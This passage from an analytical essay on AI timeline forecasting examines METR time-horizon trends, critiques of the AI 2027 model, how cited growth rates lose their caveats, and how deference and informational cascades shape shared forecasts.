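Horizons soon appeared to be growing faster than the seven-month doubling time. By January 2026, nine months after the study came out, they had grown about sixfold, which implies a doubling time of about three and a half months. METR revised its task suite that month, and on the revised data, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about 10× a year, compared with roughly 3× before 2024.

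The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been giving a rising share of their compute to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its scores. Once that share is large, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as their total compute.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a break in the trend more formally. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each of four capability measures, then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

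The three measures that accelerated were METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and Epoch's general capabilities index. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, which gives a model five attempts at a machine-learning problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well as the pair of lines. The evidence for a break is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular growth rate after it.

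METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests a further speed-up. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period includes the first year of reasoning models, so the doubling would be in addition to most of the speed-up that Epoch found.

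According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central measurement is that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that adding other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

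Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the finding was predictable but concedes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos, released to a limited group in 2026, and no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the scores of unreleased models are included.

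### Running out of long tasks

As models improved, METR ran short of tasks that the models could not do. It estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at a doubling time of four months.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

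The long tasks also have the weakest human data, since most have only estimated completion times rather than timed human attempts. METR's January note reports a colleague's worry that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Random errors would matter much less, because the trend covers a roughly ten-thousandfold range of task lengths.

The time-horizon scale may be uneven. METR had assumed that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, fitting a flexible curve instead. They found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes far less improvement than getting from 30 minutes to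 five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This could have exaggerated progress while the best models were passing through that range. It can't explain the fast growth since o3, whose horizon was already well above it. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer evaluations, which include work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

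In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the trend badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He compared extrapolated 80% horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had released for their own research work. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If the companies timed tasks by their own staff, the difference between insiders' and contractors' times could account for much of this. A constant gap of 33 times would also delay a given milestone by only five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. Four months is too short to establish a separate trend, but slower growth on real work would undermine the forecasts far more than a lower starting level.

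### The AI 2027 timelines model

The *AI 2027* scenario appeared in April 2025, within weeks of METR's study, and its timelines model used METR's data. The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, went through the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and wrote out equations that the write-up had given only in words.

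The simpler of the model's two methods starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It extends the horizon to the length each forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic, who had also worked on METR's study, chose a month and a half. Each gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

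On that curve the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. If the doublings start in April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029, whatever its initial length.

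| 80% horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 22.9 | 103 months | 41 months |
| No finite length | infinite | never | 45 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's, which delays the date by more than two years on the exponential curve but by only eight months on the superexponential one. The starting point also has little effect. When a Reddit user replaced the starting value of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, the full model's most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026. On the superexponential curve alone, that sixty-billionfold cut moves Jurkovic's date from 29 months to just under 45.

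A curve that reaches infinity can still be a reasonable approximation over a short stretch, and the model stops using the curve once it reaches the required horizon. But the date it forecasts depends mostly on the 4.5 months and the 10%. The 10% was an unexamined assumption, because the original model treated it as exactly known and applied it to tasks thousands of times longer than any that AI systems could then do reliably.

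The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research on every curve, so even its "exponential" case grows faster than exponentially. titotal ran the speed-up formula backwards from 2025 and found that it implied AI progress was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was 3–30%.

### titotal's case and Lifland's reply

titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past about equally well. One reached infinity before 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months in that year. With only eleven data points, the past could not decide between them, so the forecast depended on the arguments for a particular curve.

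The forecasters gave four reasons to expect the length of tasks AI can do to grow faster: companies were releasing models sooner after training them; going from one-month to two-month tasks seemed a smaller step for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks; the trend had recently sped up; and there might be no upper limit on the length of tasks that an AI better than humans at everything could do.

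titotal showed that the point about release dates works in the opposite direction. If the lag was seven months for an old model and one month for a new one, the two were further apart in time than their release dates suggest, and true progress was slower. Lifland agreed to remove that argument. A recent speed-up is consistent with many curves, including a one-time move to a faster exponential. The write-up itself was unsure that horizons could ever become infinite, since METR scores success outright and people also fail more often on longer tasks. That leaves the claim about difficulty, which is plausible for people but untested for AI.

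The forecasters replied that they preferred their second method, in which the shape of the curve matters less. They were right about the shape, because this method follows the horizon only to a lower threshold, then adds separate estimates for gaps such as working in large codebases. According to titotal, the central estimates give about 18 months for the horizon stage and 24.5 months for the gaps.

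This method is supposed to start from the date when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The code used a date that each forecaster entered by hand, rather than one calculated from the fitted curve in the write-up. Lifland said the curve had "informed" the dates and agreed to make the difference clear. titotal had called the omission a falsehood, but withdrew the word after finding the hand-entered dates in a table.

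Lifland also accepted that a widely shared graph of the AI 2027 forecast did not represent the model. In its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Some versions of the graph also showed 50% horizons, although the model uses 80% ones. In June 2025 he released a revised model that replaced the fixed 10% with a range and made his forecast dates about two years later. He also raised the chance that growth would eventually become superexponential, often after a delay, to about 90%. titotal found this assumption no better supported than before, and Lifland continued to disagree with titotal on method.

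titotal's conclusion was that people should not base major decisions on such models and should look for plans that work under a wide range of dates. That is good advice where such plans exist. A funder choosing between a two-year project and a fifteen-year one still needs some view about timing, and a forecast from intuition would hide its assumptions where titotal could not have found them. The model's openness is a real point in its favour, though it doesn't make the output any more accurate.

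### Later dates, then earlier ones

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The new version ties the time horizon to effective compute and forecasts the Automated Coder, a somewhat weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. Despite the weaker milestone, its dates were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was late 2029, while the *AI 2027* scenario had the superhuman coder arriving in March 2027.

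The new model kept a version of the sensitive parameter, now called the "doubling difficulty growth factor". According to METR's January note, changing this number alone can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing it.

By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier, to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project had switched to METR's revised tasks and added three new models. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

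Opus 4.6 therefore influenced Kokotajlo's forecast twice, as a data point in the trend and as a reason to lower the target. Both uses are defensible, but they are not separate evidence. The forecast also relied on growth speeding up further. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and a working year is 10.7 doublings longer. At four months each, those doublings would take 43 months and end in September 2029, more than a year after his median.

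### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two more ways of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did, and people disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend would be.

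Their preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2×, the doubling time at five months (partly in deference to other researchers) and the level for an Automated Coder at 20×:

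(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19, which is 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. This method is much less sensitive to its target than the time-horizon method is: requiring 32×, the full model's median figure, adds less than four months. It is more sensitive to current uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo considered 1.04× roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study that found 1.04× to 1.2× and probably understated the true figure. The forecast is 44 months when starting from 1.04× and 13 months when starting from 4×, the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff.

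The doubling time also draws on staff surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. The team lengthened this to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos was ahead of the company's usual trend. They acknowledged that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argued that the growth rate would be unaffected unless the bias was increasing. This is right if staff overstate uplift minus 1 by a constant factor, but enthusiasm for a new model could easily make the bias grow, and the two surveys alone can't rule this out. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) had found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, citing its sample size, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

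The revenue method assumes that the leading developer's revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first builds an Automated Coder. Current revenue is easy to find because companies report it, but revenue also depends on prices and on how much compute a company reserves for customers.

Industry-wide growth rates can also mislead. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8× in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3–4× a year and Anthropic 10×. As Anthropic's share rises, the combined rate rises towards 10× even if neither company speeds up. The August update used 5–7× a year for the leading company, based on an expected slowdown.

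### How independent the three methods are

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue "independently" gave him basically the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the parameters before calculating the dates. The team said they had tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, except that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift parameters. They also acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

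Someone who already expects coding automation around 2028 can arrive at that date without calculating it, because the required horizon, the current uplift and the revenue threshold are all judgements about how close today's models are to replacing engineers. Someone who thinks the models are close will tend to choose a short horizon, a high uplift and a low revenue threshold.

The methods also have most of their calculations in common. In the full model, each one estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the model then converts that amount into a date using the same assumptions about chips, researchers and AI-assisted research. If compute grows more slowly than assumed, all three dates will be too early. The evidence also overlaps, since the methods rely heavily on Anthropic's models, staff surveys and revenue.

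The value of agreement depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If each method has a typical error of s, the average of the three has a typical error of

s × √((1 + 2ρ) ÷ 3)

where ρ is the correlation between any two of the errors. Suppose s is two years. With independent errors, the average is typically off by about 1.2 years. If ρ is 0.8, it is off by about 1.9, barely better than a single method. Nobody has measured ρ for these three, but the shared people, model and data all push it up.

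The agreement still provides some information, because uplift does not depend on what horizon an Automated Coder needs and so partially checks the weakest part of the older method. In a better test, forecasters who disagree about timelines would set the inputs for different methods without seeing one another's answers. Kokotajlo also counted a fourth method, which adjusts *AI 2027* for the pace of events so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had put that pace at about 65% of the scenario's and later at 75%, but largely the same team wrote the scenario.

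The forecasts moved again within three months. After METR assessed Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up progress at the company by about 1.7×, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's human research staff, would arrive before 2029. In November all of the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They published quickly because of the urgency and warned that their modelling might contain errors. The change was based on METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up, and METR had said it would not be surprised if the true figure was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

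## How numbers lose their caveats as they are cited

Forecasters usually take a growth rate from a published estimate rather than measuring it themselves. The estimate has an uncertainty interval and applies to a particular field and period, but a later author can omit any of these details without writing anything false. Researchers who study other sciences call such changes citation distortion and have shown that a claim can come to look well established through citation alone.

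### Greenberg's study of a medical claim

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg studied how papers cited a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists believed that patients' muscles produce β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the muscles. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations between them. He noted which papers contained experimental data on the claim, and whether each citation supported it, criticised it or did neither.

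Ten papers had relevant data. Four supported the claim, all from the same laboratory, and the other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six, from independent laboratories, reported no affected muscle fibres in 28 of their combined 35 patients and five or fewer in each of the rest, although a typical sample contains thousands. The four supportive papers still received 94% of the 214 citations to these data.

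Much of the claim's support passed through papers with no data of their own. Greenberg counted citation paths, or chains of references. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to B to C. The 675 citations formed 220,553 supportive paths, and 95% of these ran through four review articles by one research group. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive paths grew 777-fold. Greenberg uses the term "amplification" for this growth of support without new data.

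Other citations changed what the cited paper had reported. One study found no β amyloid or related protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Greenberg calls this citation diversion. Another paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it for the claim that the deposits come first. He calls this transmutation, because a hypothesis was presented as fact without any new experiment.

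Greenberg tested how much the one-sided citing mattered by simulating a network in which every supportive statement also cited the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the network's authorities. He did not test whether the claim was true. Because he studied only one claim, his percentages don't measure how common such distortion is elsewhere.

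*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to two numbers, so it is a closer parallel to AI growth rates. Thousands of documents state that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of its freshwater withdrawals. Between 60% and 80% of the citation paths led to documents that had no supporting data or did not contain the number. Authors turned a hedged figure into a firm one in 9% of the paths, but did the reverse in about 8%.

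When Puy and colleagues recalculated the two shares from the available data, they got 18–50% for crops and 45–90% for water. Both familiar figures fall inside those ranges, so they may be about right even though they were badly cited.

### Tracing figures in AI forecasts

It is unclear whether anyone has built a citation network like Greenberg's for AI forecasts. Building one would be harder, because he could search a single index of medical papers, while AI forecasts appear in blog posts, newsletters and web pages that their owners revise without notice. The alternative, tracing individual figures through named documents, can show that a caveat disappeared at a particular step, but not how often caveats disappear across the field.

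Four changes to a cited number matter most for a forecast. An author may copy the central estimate without its range, or apply a figure from a narrow field to a broad one, as Cotra did with image classifiers. An author may also treat a past rate as a future one, or count related estimates as independent confirmation.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

Amodei and Hernandez hedged their figure in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). They aimed for each estimate to be accurate only to within a factor of two or three, and they wrote that past trends could not show how long this one would last. They also noted that the compute used to train a single model differs greatly from total computing capacity.

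A day later, the trade publication Synced reported the story in *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018). The article explained that the analysis covered the largest models since 2012, but its headline presented the trend in the present tense as a general fact about AI.

AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) was published on the same date as the Synced article and kept the caveats. It limited the 3.5-month figure to the largest training runs of 2012 to 2018 and added that AI Impacts had not verified the calculations. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* pointed out that the data described only the best-funded projects. Such data imply little about future progress if what matters is the computing power a typical talented researcher can use.

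Both 2018 pages give a doubling time of 3.5 months because OpenAI first published that number and later changed it to 3.4. OpenAI also changed the Moore's law doubling time it used for comparison from 18 months to two years. The AI Impacts entry still quotes the original wording, without either correction. The outdated 3.5-month figure does no harm here, since using 3.4 months instead changes the projected growth over six years by a factor of only 1.5.

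Losing the error margin also did little harm. If the estimates for the first and last models were each wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the true increase would be 33,000-fold or 2.7 million-fold instead of 300,000-fold, and the doubling time would be 4.1 or 2.9 months instead of 3.4. Both doubling times are well short of the six months that Sevilla and colleagues found over a longer period. Losing the dates did far more harm, because the trend ended at about the time OpenAI published it. Anyone who used 3.4 months as the current doubling time after 2018 soon overestimated compute by a large factor.

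### Algorithmic progress of 3× a year

The 3× figure comes from the 2024 study of language-model pre-training, which gave a 95% interval of 1.8× to 6.3× a year. The figure was later used to help answer a different question, whether AI that can do AI research would set off a "software intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which better AI finds better algorithms at an accelerating pace.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain that the answer depends on the returns to research, r. If doubling the research input doubles software efficiency, r is 1. Above 1, each round of improvement more than pays for the next and progress accelerates. One of their methods divides the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs at OpenAI. With their figures, this gives:

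r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The growth rates are continuous, so 1.1 corresponds to 3× a year. The 1.3 is growth in OpenAI's spending on compute, the 0.85 is growth in its staff, and 0.67 and 0.33 are their respective weights. Ho and Whitfill then divide r by three for the case where AI supplies plenty of new researchers but no extra compute for their experiments. The table repeats the calculation with other rates of software progress.

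| Software progress | r | r with no growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3× a year | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 10× a year | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50× a year | 3.4 | 1.1 |

If software progress is 3× a year, r is just below the threshold of 1. Three months later, Ho's best guess was 10×, and his interval of 2× to 50× puts r anywhere from well below 1 to well above it. In their joint article, Ho and Whitfill warned that the evidence for constant software progress was weak, and they gave wide intervals for a second method based on counts of published papers. But the OpenAI calculation used a single value for software progress, so a reader who copies only its result leaves out the warning.

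Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses the 3× figure implicitly. It assumes that effective compute has grown about 10× a year and that half of recent progress, measured in orders of magnitude, came from software, which implies that software improved 3.2× a year. Forethought estimates that software could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, and uses the 10× rate to convert this into 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. If software instead improves 10× a year and training compute grows 5×, effective compute grows 50× a year, and the same improvement equals only 3.5 to 9.4 years of progress.

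Elsewhere in its model, Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, or 16× a year. This is inconsistent with 3.2× unless the two numbers measure different things. Forethought gives ranges for its main parameters and says it doesn't put much faith in the specific results, but it gives no range for the conversion from orders of magnitude to years.

Other authors have handled these rates more carefully. Davidson asked whether Epoch's nine-month halving time for computer vision would still hold in an intelligence explosion before applying it to one. Researchers had much more hardware each year during that trend, so they may have been finding algorithms that worked only at the new scale. In Davidson's scenario, the amount of hardware stays fixed. OpenAI's 16-month estimate partly avoids this problem by holding capability constant, and Davidson treated the gap between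 the two estimates as a reason to lower his estimate of r.

Ho wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that it made no sense to state confidently that progress was 3× a year, or any other particular number. His appendix lists each estimate with its interval, if it has one, and the stage of training it covers. The figure 3× appears there three times: for the 2024 language-model study, for a 2025 analysis by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (with a range of 2× to 40×), and for Anthropic's informal guess about post-training. Anyone who reads only the central estimates will see three sources in agreement, although the Anthropic guess concerns a different stage of training and came with no reasoning.

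### METR's seven-month doubling

METR's doubling time of 207 days had a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days and applied mostly to software tasks at a 50% success rate. Leaving out the interval makes a moderate difference. Going from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes 6.5 doublings, which is 3.7 years at 207 days per doubling and 3.0 to 4.3 years across the interval.

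Leaving out the word "software" matters more. METR found much shorter horizons for models that operate a computer by looking at its screen. If progress is equally fast in both fields, those models would reach the same milestone three to almost four years later.

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* used METR's data but started from a faster recent rate instead of the seven-month one. In some runs, its forecasters also added an acceleration and treated its size as known. METR's researchers had projected their trend forward too, but they warned that their interval did not allow for the trend itself changing.

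The model's results changed again when they circulated as a graph that did not match the model. The forecasters, not readers, introduced the mismatch, and titotal found it by comparing the graph with the published code. Lifland accepted the criticism and later gave a range for the acceleration, adding a caveat that had been missing at the start.

### Three estimates that seem to agree

Byrnes opens *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* with three estimates of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was about 4× a year, a halving time of 6 months. Gundlach and colleagues found about 3× a year, or 7½ months. Byrnes thinks these numbers describe three different things, and he is joking when he says that such close agreement must mean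 the conclusion is solid.

He thinks Epoch's figure largely reflects one scale-dependent gain, the switch to Transformers, while Gundlach's reflects lower running costs, mainly from distillation. He suspects Amodei's figure includes some hardware gains twice.

Byrnes gives an example of how this could happen. A company trains at 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips. Connecting them all is difficult, so the rate drops to 40%. The company's engineers get the rate back to 60%, and the company may record this 1.5× gain as algorithmic progress. But an outside forecaster has already counted the new chips as growth in compute, assuming they run at the usual 60%. If the forecaster multiplies that growth by the company's figure for algorithmic progress, the forecast counts the 1.5× twice.

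Byrnes also doubts the size of Amodei's figure. Progress of 4× a year for seven years would make a 16,000-fold gain, far more than Byrnes can account for. But Amodei did not claim a constant rate. He mentioned his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year and thought progress had probably sped up since. Byrnes replies that Amodei must still mean at least 3,000× over the period. Amodei's figure is itself a guess, and Byrnes admits that he is still confused about what it counts and has never trained a language model, so this part of his argument is also a guess.

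The objection about running costs is much stronger. The price of running a model at a given level of quality could fall exactly 3× a year while the compute needed to train one fell at some other rate, so Gundlach's result can't confirm the training estimates, whether or not Byrnes is right about the other two. Puy and colleagues found the same kind of confusion in the irrigation literature, where authors cited irrigation's 70% share of water withdrawals as its share of water consumption, although much of the water farmers withdraw flows back.

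Amodei's guess of 4× concerns training, and Ho cites it as corroboration for fast progress. It deserves some weight because Amodei can see results inside Anthropic that outsiders can't. But he pointed readers to another published estimate right after giving his own, so he did not form it independently. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of his guess comes from internal evidence and how much from published figures.

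The same difficulty affects forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Forethought combined several methods to estimate how much fully automated research would speed up software progress, and settled on a median of 8×. One method starts from the *AI 2027* team's interviews with AI researchers and gives 21×. Another uses that team's own list of likely speed-ups and gives 5× for a superhuman coder and 417× for a superhuman researcher.

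Forethought compares its forecast with the one in *AI 2027* and puts the chance of an explosion faster than that scenario's median at about 20%. The two models work differently but share evidence on one of the most important inputs. Forethought also says that both its paper and an earlier one by Eth and Davidson "draw heavily" on a 2024 study by Besiroglu and colleagues. Because Forethought discloses these shared sources, readers can give less weight to the agreement between the results.

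### Epoch as a common source

Many forecasts draw on Epoch's work. Crox and Alexander both used its growth rates to update older models, the AI Futures Project uses its capabilities index, and METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on Anthropic's own version of that index. Ho acknowledges that he is first author on three of the seven estimates in his appendix.

Sharing definitions, data and code has advantages. Forecasters who use the same definitions can find out why they disagree, as the comparison of Crox's and Alexander's figures showed. Open data and code also let critics find mistakes. Whitfill found a bug in the code for the 2024 language-model study, which turned out to have little effect. He then found the selection problem, which may have a large one. If every forecaster had to collect their own data, many would have samples as small as OpenAI's fifteen models.

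A shared source can also become outdated without its users noticing. Aquastat, a United Nations database, is the most cited source for both irrigation figures. Its data on irrigated grain cover only 47 countries, and Puy and colleagues found that almost all the values were imputed and had not changed since 1995. Epoch maintains its data far better and updated its trends page in November 2026.

Some uncertainty still disappears between Epoch AI's own pages. *Training compute of frontier AI models* "tentatively" concluded that compute was growing 4–5× a year. It could not rule out an acceleration and also found some evidence of a slowdown. Epoch's trends page omits these doubts, gives 5× a year with no interval, and adds that the trends appear set to continue through 2030. The 5× may reflect newer data, since it covers only frontier language models from 2020 onward. The practical difference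 is small, but the trends page is easier to copy from.

The greater risk is an error that every user inherits. The formula given earlier for averaging three forecasts with correlated errors extends to any number n of estimates:

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If the estimates' errors have a correlation ρ of 0.5, averaging five estimates reduces the error by 23%, and averaging any number of them can't reduce it by more than 29%. The published estimates of algorithmic progress probably share errors. Ho notes that all the pre-training estimates he compared came from observing models that developers chose to build, and that earlier work mostly ignored better data and gains that depend on scale. He still doubts that several approaches found rapid progress by coincidence. Their agreement supports the view that progress is fast, but not any particular estimate of the rate.

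Experiments would help more than further analysis of the same models, because the experiments' errors would come from different sources. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing data and algorithms separately, and giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much they can still discover. But even experiments may rely partly on Epoch's data. When Gundlach and colleagues converted their small-scale tests of Transformers and LSTMs into a yearly rate, they used that data to decide how large a training run to assume for each year.

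## Who defers to whom on AI timelines

Most people who need a date for advanced AI take it from somebody they trust, perhaps adjusting it a little, instead of building their own model. Deference means adopting a forecast because of who made it, without working through the reasons. This often makes sense, but if many people defer to the same few forecasters, a weak assumption in one forecast can shape the plans of people who have never heard of the assumption.

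### The 2022 survey

In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered a survey that asked whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reported that the two most common answers were the respondents' own view and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order only slightly.

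Clarke also grouped people whose views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Biological Anchors report in an Open Philanthropy group, and Yudkowsky with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The first grouping seems right, since Karnofsky led the organisation and Cotra had relied on her colleague Christiano's reading of Grace's survey. A respondent who listed all three people was therefore citing something much closer to one source than to three independent ones.

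The sample was self-selected, so it may not represent forum users, let alone everyone whose work depends on timelines. The survey recorded ranks and not weights, so someone who copied Cotra's date looks the same as someone who moved a few years towards it. Cotra had also brought her median forward from about 2050 to about 2040 two months earlier, so a respondent who named her could have had either year in mind.

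Second-hand deference is a bigger problem, because the survey could not detect it. Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often themselves deferred to those named most. The "own view" answers are doubtful too, since people like to think they have worked things out for themselves. One LessWrong user later admitted to having probably given that answer, even though their view came partly from picking up the beliefs of a group they spent time with. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had also influenced this user more than the methods behind those dates seemed to justify. Respondents probably deferred more than they reported, by an unknown amount.

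Clarke was surprised by how little weight respondents gave to surveys of AI experts and to Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts. Another EA Forum user, Vasco Grilo, pointed out that Epoch had given more weight to Metaculus and less to Cotra than the respondents did. No later survey appears to have included the same question, so the latest ranking is four years old.

### How a cascade forms

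Two papers from 1992 explain how sensible people can all settle on the same wrong answer. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Abhijit Banerjee imagined 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking that A is very slightly more likely to be better. Ninety-nine people then get a private tip for B, but the one person with a tip for A chooses first and picks A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels out their own tip for B, so they follow the slight initial preference and also pick A. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice, because the second would have picked A with either tip. The third therefore faces the same decision as the second and picks A, as does everyone after them.

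Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch named informational cascades in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade starts when other people's earlier choices outweigh a newcomer's own evidence. The newcomer then follows the others, so no one else learns of that evidence.

Suppose six people say in turn whether advanced AI will arrive early or late. The two outcomes are equally likely at the start, and each person has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. They hear the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them, and anyone who still finds the two outcomes equally likely follows their own evidence.

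| Person | Own evidence | Odds of "early", given all they know | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | early | 2.3 to 1 | early |
| 2 | early | 5.4 to 1 | early |
| 3 | late | 2.3 to 1 | early |
| 4 | late | 2.3 to 1 | early |
| 5 | late | 2.3 to 1 | early |
| 6 | late | 2.3 to 1 | early |

Four of the six had evidence for "late", but all six said "early". A seventh person hears six people agree, when only the first two answers contain any information. Under these rules the cascade settles on the wrong answer about 15% of the time:

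0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.155

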